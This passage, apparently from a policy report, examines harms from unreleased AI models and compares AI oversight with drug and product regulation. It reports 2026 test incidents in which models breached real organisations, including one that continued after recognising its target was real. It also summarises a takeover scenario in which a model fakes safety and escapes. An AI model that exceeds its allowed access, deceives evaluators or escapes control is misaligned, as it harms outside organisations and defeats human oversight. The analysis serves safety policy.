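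OpenAI isolated the research model's weights, delayed training of its most advanced models and now monitors every training run and test in which a model this capable uses tools. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company called the attack a "warning shot", and one of the independent investigators agreed in Planned Obsolescence, adding that it might be the last one.

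### Breaches during outside testing

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude entered the real systems of three organisations while trying to complete an exercise against a fictional company. The earliest incident occurred in April.

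The worst affected organisation lost credentials, and Claude gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another incident, Claude published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. In the third, Claude compromised an application belonging to a company unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of the announcement, and neither had noticed anything.

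Anthropic had hired the firm Irregular to run these tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. Claude therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 suspected this but convinced itself otherwise, while an unreleased research model stopped once it realised. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That reasonably describes how the incidents began, but it fits Opus 4.7's decision to continue less well.

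Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 10,000 of those transcripts, chosen at random, would have had about a 65% chance of finding none of the six. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing firm Irregular, puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and says the breaches were hard to detect because the logs of a hacking test naturally look like hacking.

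The same fault affected three other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that a model had broken into a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. Irregular had told OpenAI about the break-in on 29 July. Meta confirmed a breach on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). According to people familiar with the matter cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the hacked company's internal systems.

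Google did not comment publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. The Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google said it had notified the authorities. Irregular had told the affected developers in late July. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the breaches because Gemini had stopped before doing further damage and its safety checks had worked. A company that assesses its own incidents this way can keep a break-in secret because it ended well, which prevents others from learning from it.

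Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that these announcements describe one supplier's mistake rather than four developers losing control of four models. Irregular says the same. This was a common-mode failure, in the terms used earlier, but in a test environment that several developers shared, so the four announcements are not independent evidence about AI. The total number of breaches is unknown because, as The Record noted, Irregular has described them only with words such as "several" and "a handful".

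Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review found the first signs of trouble. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the company also temporarily halted some training and reorganised.

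In a separate incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in a test that began on 25 July, and found 19 events in which they had exceeded its limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. OpenAI reported that its model had used real accounts and services without authorisation, but did not report any damage to an outside organisation.

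In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that it was reviewing further incidents from the summer, according to Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026), which quotes the Associated Press. Carlson (2026) writes in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* that agents in training or evaluation had entered Australia's Medicare statistics service, accessed a research organisation's non-public data and altered someone else's database.

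### What the incidents add to the argument

The copies of the models that breached Hugging Face and the organisations reached through Irregular's tests were being tested at the time. OpenAI's agents had begun to misbehave in training, but they harmed Hugging Face during an evaluation. Some of the models may have had public versions by then, and CyberScoop reports that Irregular's tests also included non-public ones. No customer took part in any of the breaches, so outsiders suffered harm without any public release.

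Testing was also more dangerous than ordinary use in one respect. To measure what the models could do without safeguards, OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some that protect the public versions. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Even with that reduction, public use would produce more incidents in total if it exceeded internal use by a larger factor.

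The incidents also complicate METR's advice to test earlier. Testing a model's hacking ability without safeguards resembles an experiment on a dangerous virus and needs containment for the same reason. Anthropic drew this conclusion too, writing that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

The incidents provide evidence for only one of METR's three dangers, since no thief took a model's weights and no employee set out to misuse a model. The disclosures describe stolen credentials, exposed data and altered systems but no injuries, so the damage was modest compared with the deaths and abuse that have followed public releases. The incidents make it much more plausible that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but they provide little evidence about whether one could cause a catastrophe.

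### Whether delaying release makes things safer

If unreleased models are dangerous, a rule that only delays release could keep a dangerous model where it does the most harm. AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes this argument in a post titled *Beware delaying public deployment*. The post came out about four months after Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and before the attack on Hugging Face.

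According to this argument, a check at release would come too late to prevent a takeover by AI, either for goals no human holds or on behalf of a few people. Suppose a company uses a model internally to build a more capable successor, and repeats this several times until it has a model that could take over. The takeover might happen only after the company released that model. But the model's goals would come from the earlier models that helped to build it, and by then people might no longer be able to stop the release. The model could pass its safety tests by pretending to be safe, outmanoeuvre its opponents politically, or escape. Its usefulness would also put competing companies and countries under pressure to release it.

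Delaying release also does other harm. The longer the public lacks access to the most capable models, the less time governments and researchers have to understand them, and the more power their developers accumulate. Outside researchers also lose the chance to use them to make AI safer. The writer believes a limited release to selected partners would not bring most of these benefits, and would prefer companies to release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for that research themselves. The writer's general recommendation is less drastic, and is that companies should not delay release unless they also slow development and internal deployment.

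Misuse is the best reason to delay release, because a public model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The post concludes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, has unclear effects over the next one to five years, and is more likely than not to be harmful after that, because society would be less prepared for a sudden jump in ability. Biological weapons may be a special case. They are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse to help with them without hindering many defenders.

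Another objection to release is that competitors can use a released model for their own AI research, or train their models on its answers, which would speed up the whole industry. The writer thinks this is plausibly the biggest downside of release but still guesses that the benefits outweigh it, and calls this conclusion tentative. Delaying release might also be politically useful as a first step towards restricting internal deployment.

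AI Frontiers sees more value in holding models back. The time before release can serve as an "adaptation buffer", in which cybersecurity firms use the unreleased model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar one. This works only if the developer gives defenders access, which staged access could provide without a full release.

The main disagreement is about how AI will develop. If AI soon does most of the work of building AI, whatever happens inside a developer will shape every later model, and the AI Futures argument is strong. If progress continues to depend mainly on people, delaying release by a few months does much less harm and gives time to repair faults. The attack on Hugging Face offers some support for the AI Futures argument, since the model responsible was not due for release and a delay would not have affected it. But OpenAI expects many other models, including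 ones with public weights, to reach similar abilities soon. People could then use them to attack companies deliberately.

### Which laws reach internal use

Laws about AI often take effect when a developer releases a model or puts it on the market. In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. But a regulator who relied on a broad reading of "deploy" would have to defend it in court.

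Three newer sets of rules address internal use directly: California's SB 53, a transparency law; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which enters into force at the start of 2027; and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, all three require developers of the most advanced models to plan how they will manage risks from internal use, carry out the plan, and report on their safeguards and the remaining risks.

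SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to issue a transparency report before they publicly deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The RAISE Act contains the same requirement, according to the AI Futures post. OpenAI never meant to release the model that attacked Hugging Face, so a requirement like this would never have applied to it, and only the provisions on internal use could have.

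Maheshwari and colleagues say that developers are automating more of their research while revealing little to outsiders about how they use their best models, so regular, detailed reports may be one of the few ways to find risks before they cause harm. They propose a single reporting standard for all three sets of rules. A developer would write a report whenever it began to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this use was safe. Information about threats from the company's own staff would go mainly to regulators, in confidence.

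Such a report can contain only what the developer knows. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents were already getting around its controls, but the few people who had noticed were not responsible for the response. A report OpenAI wrote then would probably have described those controls as if they worked. Requiring developers to monitor training and tests would do more to fix this problem than requiring a longer report.

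The rules also require less of developers than the July pathogen policy requires of a virologist. She needs her funding agency's approval before she starts, whereas developers, according to Maheshwari and colleagues, must plan and report but don't need permission. A model being tested at an outside firm such as Irregular is no longer used only by its developer, but it isn't public either. A law that divided all use into internal and public could therefore fail to cover outside testing, where most of the disclosed breaches occurred.

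Hugging Face and the other victims of the 2026 breaches suffered direct harm from models in testing. A developer that had to pay for such harm would have a reason to secure its tests. The AI Futures writer doubts that liability would help, arguing that internal deployment causes no direct harm and would therefore escape liability, but the breaches weaken this objection.

### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

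Released models cause harm every day, while the argument for concentrating on unreleased models is based mainly on a disaster that has not happened. Deciding which to concentrate on therefore requires an assumption about how likely that disaster is.

Suppose ordinary harms after release kill 1,000 people a year, and a catastrophe that began inside a developer would kill 10 million. Both numbers are invented. The expected number of deaths from the catastrophe is its yearly probability multiplied by 10 million:

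| Yearly chance of a catastrophe before release | Expected deaths a year before release | Expected deaths a year after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The ranking reverses when the chance is one in 10,000. If one person puts the chance at one in 1,000 and another puts it at one in 100,000, they can therefore disagree about where most of the risk lies even if they agree about every recorded incident.

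The table leaves out catastrophes that begin after release, such as a customer using a model to make a biological weapon. Let p be the yearly chance of a catastrophe that begins before release and q the chance of one that begins afterwards. Let C be the number of deaths in either, and L the number from ordinary harms after release. The risk before release is greater when

p × C > L + q × C

Dividing both sides by C gives

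p > q + L/C

With the numbers above, L/C is one in 10,000. If q is also one in 10,000, then p must exceed two in 10,000. As C grows, L/C shrinks towards zero, and the ranking comes to depend only on whether a catastrophe is more likely to begin before or after release, not on the ordinary harms. Severity alone is therefore not a reason to look only at what happens inside developers, because misuse of a public model could be just as severe. The method also has a weakness, since an analyst can make the harm to today's victims negligible in the comparison by assuming a large enough catastrophe.

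The record is still too short to estimate p. By the rule of three, ruling out a yearly chance above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Lipsitch and Inglesby had the same problem with flu, so they multiplied the rate of laboratory infections by the chance that one infection would start a pandemic. The same method for AI would multiply the number of breaches a year by the chance that a breach becomes a catastrophe. With ten breaches a year, each with a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, p would be about one in 10,000, which is where the ranking in the table reverses.

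The incidents of 2026 provide a rough minimum for the first number, but nobody has a good estimate of the second. Epidemiologists could draw on models of how flu spreads, based on long experience of real outbreaks, but there is no comparable experience of AI systems escaping human control. The breaches so far ended when the test finished, the model stopped or somebody intervened. This is slightly reassuring about those models, but less so about more capable ones.

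A funder can decide where to spend money on safety without settling which risk is larger, because the cost of reducing each risk also matters. Suppose p is one in 20,000, so the expected toll before release is 500 deaths a year, half the toll after release. If better monitoring of tests halved p, it would save an expected 250 lives a year. If the same money spent on public products reduced ordinary deaths by 10%, it would save 100. Monitoring would then be the better purchase, even though released models cause more expected deaths. OpenAI already had the monitoring software, so extending it to the July tests would probably have cost little compared with the weeks of delayed training that followed.

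## What drug regulation offers and where it fails to fit

Medicines, like AI models, can harm people during testing as well as after release. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees both stages. It decides whether a company may sell a new medicine and can demand new warnings or further studies for as long as people take the medicine. Several researchers and AI executives have therefore proposed an "FDA for AI".

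### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company with a molecule that might relieve arthritis tests it on animals and registers it with the FDA before giving it to any person. In phase I trials, the company gives the drug to a small group of people, usually healthy volunteers, to check for basic toxicity. In phases II and III, it gives the drug to patients to find out whether it works and what side effects it has. Many trials randomly give some patients a placebo (a dummy pill) or an older drug for comparison, because some people with arthritis would have heart attacks even without the new drug. Each phase usually involves more people than the one before, so a common and serious side effect should appear while few people are at risk.

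The company then sends its results to the FDA. If the agency is satisfied, it approves the drug for a stated use, such as relieving arthritis pain in adults, and approves a label that gives the doses and known risks. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other uses.

After approval, the FDA inspects factories and collects reports of adverse events, meaning harm that follows the use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. It can require the company to run more trials or change the label, and it can restrict who gets the drug, most simply by requiring a prescription. Accutane, an acne drug that causes birth defects, has stricter rules, including pregnancy tests for patients who could become pregnant. In the worst cases, the drug leaves the market.

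Companies often neglect the studies they promise to do after a drug is approved. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study the drugs further. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found that 37 of 110 medicines the FDA approved from 2009 through 2012 had no required or promised new clinical studies.

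### What 1,500 patients can show

In the 1990s, regulators in the United States, the European Union and Japan agreed on how many people should take a drug before approval if it is meant for long-term treatment of a disease that isn't life-threatening. Under their guideline, ICH E1, which the FDA published as *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), the expected total is about 1,500 people. Usually 300 to 600 of them should take the drug for six months, and at least 100 for a year. The European Medicines Agency lists the guideline as current.

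If none of the 100 patients has a serious reaction during the year, the true rate is probably no higher than 3%, by the rule of three. With 1,500 people the limit falls to one in 500, but many of them take the drug only briefly. Under the guideline, such trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. If two million people later take the medicine, a reaction that rare could still injure 2,000 of them. The number of people required can vary. Japan accepted as few as 500, while a drug with a small benefit or worrying results in animals may need more than 1,500.

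Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues measured how often safety problems emerged after approval in all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, following them for a median of 11.7 years. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that 32% had at least one later safety event, and that the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label), 59 safety announcements and 3 withdrawals.

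Approval therefore seldom proved to be a mistake that required removing the drug, but it often came before anyone understood the risks properly. The study counted actions by the FDA and companies rather than injuries, so it would miss any harm that nobody acted on. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that, of 52 cancer drugs the FDA approved through a faster route between 2011 and 2020, 36 had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That count also includes less prominent warnings, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

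AI developers can gather evidence about common faults much faster, because millions of people may use a new model within days. But they often replace a model within a year or two. If a chatbot harmed people as slowly as some of these medicines did, its developer might withdraw it for other reasons before anyone noticed the harm.

### Vioxx

In May 1999, the FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's brand of the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck hoped would damage the stomach less than older painkillers. David Graham, an FDA drug safety official, later told the Senate that one of Merck's studies before approval had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack at a low dose, but that this was not on the label (Graham 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). He did not say how many heart attacks there were in the study, and in a small study a few cases can produce a ratio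 that large.

In 2000, the VIGOR trial compared a high dose of Vioxx with the older painkiller naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach damage, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. But 0.5% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. If the groups were the same size, that is about 20 heart attacks against 4.

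VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck's researchers favoured the view that naproxen prevented them, according to NEJM Clinician. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. In April 2002, Vioxx's label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes. Graham testified that the warning had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

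The answer came from APPROVe, a trial Merck began in 2000 to test whether Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps. It enrolled 2,600 patients for three years of treatment and gave some of them a placebo, according to the Malta Medicines Authority. In 2004 it showed more heart attacks and strokes among those taking Vioxx, and because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck said the difference appeared only after 18 months, longer than ICH E1 requires anyone to take a drug before approval. But VIGOR had already raised concern, so a placebo group in that trial might have given the answer four years earlier.

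Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, when about two million people were taking it. FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) states that the agency had not required the withdrawal. Merck believed it could have kept selling the drug with a new label.

Estimates of the harm from Vioxx vary widely. Graham and colleagues used the records of a large Californian health insurer to calculate that the drug had caused nearly 28,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. Graham considered this far too low. He applied the risks from Merck's two trials to American patients and estimated 88,000 to 139,000 cases, of which he thought 30% to 40% were probably fatal, or about 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.

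A more recent study gives a much larger number for the whole world. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, start from APPROVe's 16 additional heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients and the more than 80 million people who took Vioxx:

80,000,000 × 0.016 = 1,280,000

They describe the result, about 1.3 million, as a potential total. It is probably too high, because patients in APPROVe took the drug for up to three years, and many of the 80 million must have taken it for only a few weeks. But even the lowest estimate would make Vioxx one of the worst drug safety failures in American history.

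Graham blamed the way the FDA was organised. The office that had approved Vioxx also decided whether to act against it, and his own office could only try to persuade that office to act. He also objected that the agency wanted about 95% confidence that an approved drug was harmful before it would act. Companies must show with the same confidence that a drug works before it is approved, which protects patients, but he argued that applying this standard to evidence of harm protects the drug instead. Graham was defending his own research against his managers, and FDA officials disputed the criticism at the same hearing, according to HealthDay's *FDA, Drug Industry Under Fire on Safety* (2004). But his point about the standard of proof does not depend on who was right about Vioxx. An AI developer has an even stronger conflict of interest, since it profits from its model and also decides when evidence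 of harm is good enough to withdraw it.

### Finding a signal in voluntary reports

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, still relies heavily on reports that doctors and patients choose to send. These reports don't include how many people took a drug without trouble, so analysts cannot calculate a harm rate from them and instead compare the reports with one another.

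Suppose a database contains a million reports about all medicines, and 1% of them mention a heart attack. A new painkiller has 2,000 reports, of which 60 mention one. If heart attacks were as common in its reports as in the whole database, the expected number would be

2,000 × 0.01 = 20

The observed number is three times the expected number. Analysts call this disproportionality and treat a high enough ratio as a signal. A signal is a reason to investigate, not proof that the painkiller is the cause, because its users might be older than other patients.

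Ratios based on few reports are unreliable. A single report where analysts expected 0.2 gives a ratio of five, but it could easily be due to chance. Some methods therefore pull such ratios towards one and use a cautious lower estimate. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) used a measure of this kind, called EB05, and counted a value of two or more as a signal.

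More than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported, according to an estimate that Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite. If doctors underreported every kind of reaction equally, the ratio would stay about the same. The greater problem is that doctors report the reactions they suspect a drug caused. Heart attacks are common in older people with arthritis, so a doctor may not suspect the painkiller. If doctors had sent only 15 of the 60 heart attack reports in the example, the drug would have 1,955 reports in total and about 20 expected heart attack reports. The ratio would fall to 0.77, and the painkiller would look safer than average.

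Something like this probably happened with Vioxx. Patadia and colleagues searched the World Health Organization's database and found that Vioxx crossed the threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn it. Of the 2,422 heart attacks that people eventually reported, 93% had occurred before the withdrawal. New reports jumped in 2006 and again in 2008, perhaps because lawsuits encouraged people to report old cases.

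Patadia and colleagues' search may have made voluntary reports look worse than they were, because it included "acute myocardial infarction" and two less common terms but not "myocardial infarction", the ordinary medical name for a heart attack. FDA staff had also written two reports on possible cardiovascular reactions to Vioxx as early as February 2001, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

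Later studies found that health records showed the risk earlier, because they include heart attacks that nobody blamed on a drug. Patadia and colleagues examined European databases covering 30 million people. By the third quarter of 2000, patients had heart attacks about 4.5 times as often while taking Vioxx as when they were not, though the method did not correct for differences between these patients. Moslemzadeh and colleagues partly avoided this problem in British records by comparing each patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with that patient's earlier use. The signal appeared within two years of the launch.

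Both teams already knew what they were looking for. A system that checked 10,000 harmless combinations of drug and illness, with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm on each, would raise about 250 false alarms, and someone would have to decide which of its signals to pursue.

A chatbot developer's logs, like health records, include cases nobody complained about. Complaints alone could be as misleading as they were for Vioxx, since Claude's users were unusually likely to approve of potentially harmful conversations. But unlike hospital records, which show a patient's heart attack, chatbot logs rarely show whether somebody acted on bad advice, because they end when the user closes the app. Linking the logs to medical records could help researchers find out, but would considerably reduce users' privacy.

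### Staged access as a clinical trial

Each step in a medicine's life has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Medicine | Closest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Animal tests and phase I trials | Test prompts, red teaming and staff use | The developer usually needs no permission |
| Phase II and III trials | Staged access | The developer chooses the users and what to measure |
| Approval for a stated use | The developer's decision to release | A general-purpose model has no single use |
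| Label | System card and rules for users | Downstream developers can alter the model |
| Adverse-event reports | Complaints and incident databases | Reports often leave out which version was involved |
| Required further studies | Studies of real conversations | Most are voluntary |
| Restricted distribution | Giving some abilities only to vetted customers | It fails once the weights are public |
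| Withdrawal | Restoring an earlier version | It can take a day, but does not reach downloaded copies |

Staged access and phased trials both expose a few people first. In a drug trial, however, the company must decide in advance which outcomes it will measure, patients consent to the experiment, and the FDA judges the results. An AI developer can start with whichever users it likes and widen access when it is satisfied.

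OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was in one respect better than much of the evidence the FDA had seen on Vioxx, because it compared the update with the product people were already using. But the test did not measure sycophancy, so a rule requiring tests on small groups would not have prevented the release. A regulator who had to agree to the measurements in advance might have asked for a measure of sycophancy.

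Developers can also run far larger experiments than drug companies. Suppose an update doubles the share of users who suffer a particular harm, from one to two in 10,000. A trial with 750 people in each group would probably record no cases. With a million users in each group, the developer would expect about 100 cases with the old version and 200 with the new one, a difference too large to be chance. But the developer would have to be able to recognise the harm, and it would be doubling the risk for a million people, most of whom would not know they were in an experiment.

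Watching the first users for side effects is not enough for models that are good at hacking or biology, because the danger comes from what a criminal might do with the model, and a developer will not include criminals in its first group. A smooth trial with trusted companies therefore provides little evidence about misuse after a wider release. Its main value may be that it gives defenders time to repair their systems, a benefit that drug trials don't offer.

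The FDA's control over trials also covers the period before sale, which is when the breaches of 2026 occurred. A company may not give people an unapproved drug without the FDA's permission, even if it isn't selling the drug yet or never plans to. A similar rule for AI would require permission before a developer gave a capable model access to tools and the internet, even for a test.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

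In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests, such as one for whether they could copy themselves, and independent experts would audit the results. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, called for an agency like the FDA that would weigh risks and benefits before large-scale deployment. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson opposed the idea, arguing that requiring approval before sale would cause technological stagnation.

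Carpenter and Ezell think much of this debate relied on vague metaphors. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may proceed. The power to refuse gives a company a reason to test thoroughly. It also affects companies whose products are already on sale, because drug companies earn most from their newest drugs and need the FDA's goodwill for the next one.

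The system works for medicines partly because of conditions the FDA did not create by itself. A molecule stays the same, so the agency knows what it is approving and can combine evidence from thousands of patients. Companies cannot easily hide a trial that involves hospitals and professional statisticians. Doctors and insurers provide a second check, since a drug they refuse to prescribe or pay for will hardly sell.

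According to Carpenter and Ezell, the most capable AI models meet few of these conditions. Fine-tuning can change a model so much that it is unclear whether it counts as a new product. Approval might have to begin before training, because someone could steal an unreleased model's weights, whereas an abandoned drug poses little danger on a shelf. Regulators may miss small or foreign developers, though the computing power needed for training could reveal them.

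Their most serious objection is that tests of AI models may miss important risks. Researchers have studied how drugs damage the liver for decades and can estimate how likely that damage is. They cannot assign a probability to many AI risks, and they may not have thought of some at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A regulator who required red teaming could similarly approve a model because nobody had thought to test for the disaster it might cause.

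Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out requiring approval for AI. When the federal government began regulating medicines in 1906, it could only inspect and remove most of them once they were on sale. In 1938, after an untested liquid medicine killed about 100 people, many of them children, Congress required safety information before approval. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it also required proof that drugs worked. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, could similarly teach regulators what to test for. They acknowledge that under this plan, the first serious lesson could be an irreversible catastrophe.

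Two research institutes studied the FDA and disagreed about where AI regulation should require approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, argues that foundation models (general-purpose models such as GPT-4) are at least as complex as the medical devices that the FDA considers riskiest, and that their risks may be as severe. It recommends that a regulator approve the models before sale, because their risks spread to every product built on them, and that products in high-risk areas need a second approval. After release, developers would have to report incidents and near misses, and suspend a model that proved harmful.

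AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) considers the FDA's methods most suitable for finished products, though it takes no position on whether to create a new agency. A regulator can test whether a program detects skin cancer, but it may be impossible to list every harm that a general-purpose model might cause. For such models, AI Now would look to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. AI Now would still require developers to document their base models so that others could evaluate the products built on them.

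The disagreement is smaller if the regulator tests the model and the products built on it separately, just as developers can divide their safeguards between the two. It could test the model once for whether it gives help with nerve agents, and test a letting agent's AI assistant for whether it leaks information about tenants' debts.

The institutes also differ on industry fees. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends mandatory fees to pay for an independent regulator. AI Now accepts that such fees let the FDA hire enough staff, but warns that the agency has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews. AI developers already know more about their models than officials do, so it would be a mistake to make the regulator answer to them for its budget too. Having a legislature set and collect the fees would avoid most of this problem.

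According to both reports, the FDA is useful for more than rejecting drugs. Companies need evidence to sell their products, so they learn how the products work, and much of what they learn becomes public. AI Now thinks that documentation requirements alone would improve AI considerably. These requirements may be the easiest part of drug regulation to copy, since no one has to define an acceptable level of risk first.

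### Where a model differs from a medicine

A medicine has a stated use, and the FDA judges its side effects against that use. The agency can accept hair loss from a cancer drug but not from a headache pill. But people use the same chatbot for tax questions, homework and chest pain. The FDA's rules cover medical software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, so the developer of a general chatbot can deny that intention even when the chatbot gives the same advice about chest pain as a regulated product. A regulator could judge the common uses separately, starting with those where mistakes are most dangerous, but users would keep finding others.

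Even for one use, there may be no agreed measure of benefit. AI Now argues that policymakers have studied AI's harms without asking developers to show that their products work. Without that evidence, nobody can judge whether the benefits justify the harms. A chatbot that comforts a thousand lonely people and leaves ten others more isolated might be worth keeping, but a regulator would need to measure both effects over months and compare them with how the users would have fared without it.

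The FDA often accepts a substitute measure, such as a smaller tumour, in place of the benefit patients care about, such as a longer life, because it can measure the substitute sooner. Carpenter and Ezell note that experts still argue about this practice. AI developers also rely on substitutes, mainly benchmark scores and user ratings. GPT-4o's ratings improved while the product got worse, much as a drug can shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer.

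Frequent updates make AI models hard to review the way drugs are reviewed. If a review took six months and a developer updated its model every month, the reviewed version would be six updates old by the time the review ended. Evidence from one version might not apply to the next, and reviewing every update would delay fixes as well as harmful changes. A regulator could instead approve a range of changes in advance, along with tests that each update must pass. That would help with planned changes, but the GPT-4o update was planned and seemed minor, so it might have fallen within the approved range.

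The last difference is who gets hurt. A patient who takes a medicine usually bears its risks and receives its benefits, with exceptions such as the children whom thalidomide harmed before birth. When someone uses Grok to undress a stranger in a photograph, the user gets the image he wanted but the stranger is harmed. A trial that followed only Grok's users would have recorded no injury. AI Now similarly distinguishes the organisations that buy an AI system from the people they use it on, who often have less power. A regulator would have to look for harm among the people AI is used on, many of whom don't know which model was involved or that anyone used one.

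### AI medical devices already on sale

The FDA already regulates AI in medicine, where software that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment can count as a medical device. This software has a clear intended use, so if the FDA's methods suit finished AI products, they should work here. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute found weaknesses in how devices reach the market and in how the agency monitors them afterwards.

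Many devices reach the market through a faster route in which the maker shows that a new device resembles one already on sale. The new device can then serve as the comparison for another. Reviews of this route have found that, over several generations, devices can drift far from the use the FDA first approved, which the Ada Lovelace Institute calls "predicate creep". Software makes such drift easy because changing it is cheaper than redesigning a hip implant.

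Monitoring devices after sale is harder still, because faulty software often causes no obvious injury. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes algorithms that underestimated the medical needs of Black patients because they used past health care spending as a measure of need. If a health system has spent less on one group than on another with the same illnesses, such an algorithm will repeat the difference. A patient who does not receive extra care has no reason to report the software. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares groups of patients, and the institute warns that monitoring one device at a time may miss it. Small-scale illegal use of medical software can also be hard to find.

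AI Now similarly concludes that, across the agency, the FDA has the most power before a product goes on sale, when the company needs its permission, and far less afterwards. Neither institute measures how many patients faulty AI devices have harmed, so their evidence shows weaknesses in the system but not how much harm they have caused.

Suppose a program that reads X-rays misses 5% of tumours in its approval study, then 10% after a hospital buys a new scanner. It would miss 50 more patients for every 1,000 with tumours. Each would look like an ordinary case of late diagnosis, just as each heart attack in a Vioxx patient looked like an ordinary heart attack in an older person. The hospital could find the fault by regularly comparing the program's readings with later diagnoses, but it would have to keep the readings and record which version of the program produced them.

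## What consumer-product law offers and where it fails to fit

A company can sell a new toaster without a regulator's approval. Some safety standards are compulsory, but many are voluntary. If the toaster proves dangerous, the company must tell the authorities, recall it and compensate the people it injured. Lawmakers who applied this model to AI would not have to decide in advance whether a chatbot was safe for every purpose, which is the hardest part of an "FDA for AI". But product law is often enforced only after someone has been hurt.

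### The duty to report a hazard

In the United States, section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act obliges manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report dangerous products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). According to the statute's text on GovInfo, a firm must "immediately inform" the commission if it has information suggesting that a product:

- breaks a consumer product safety rule, or a voluntary standard on which the commission has relied
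- breaks any other rule, standard or ban that the commission enforces
- contains a defect that could create a substantial product hazard
- creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death

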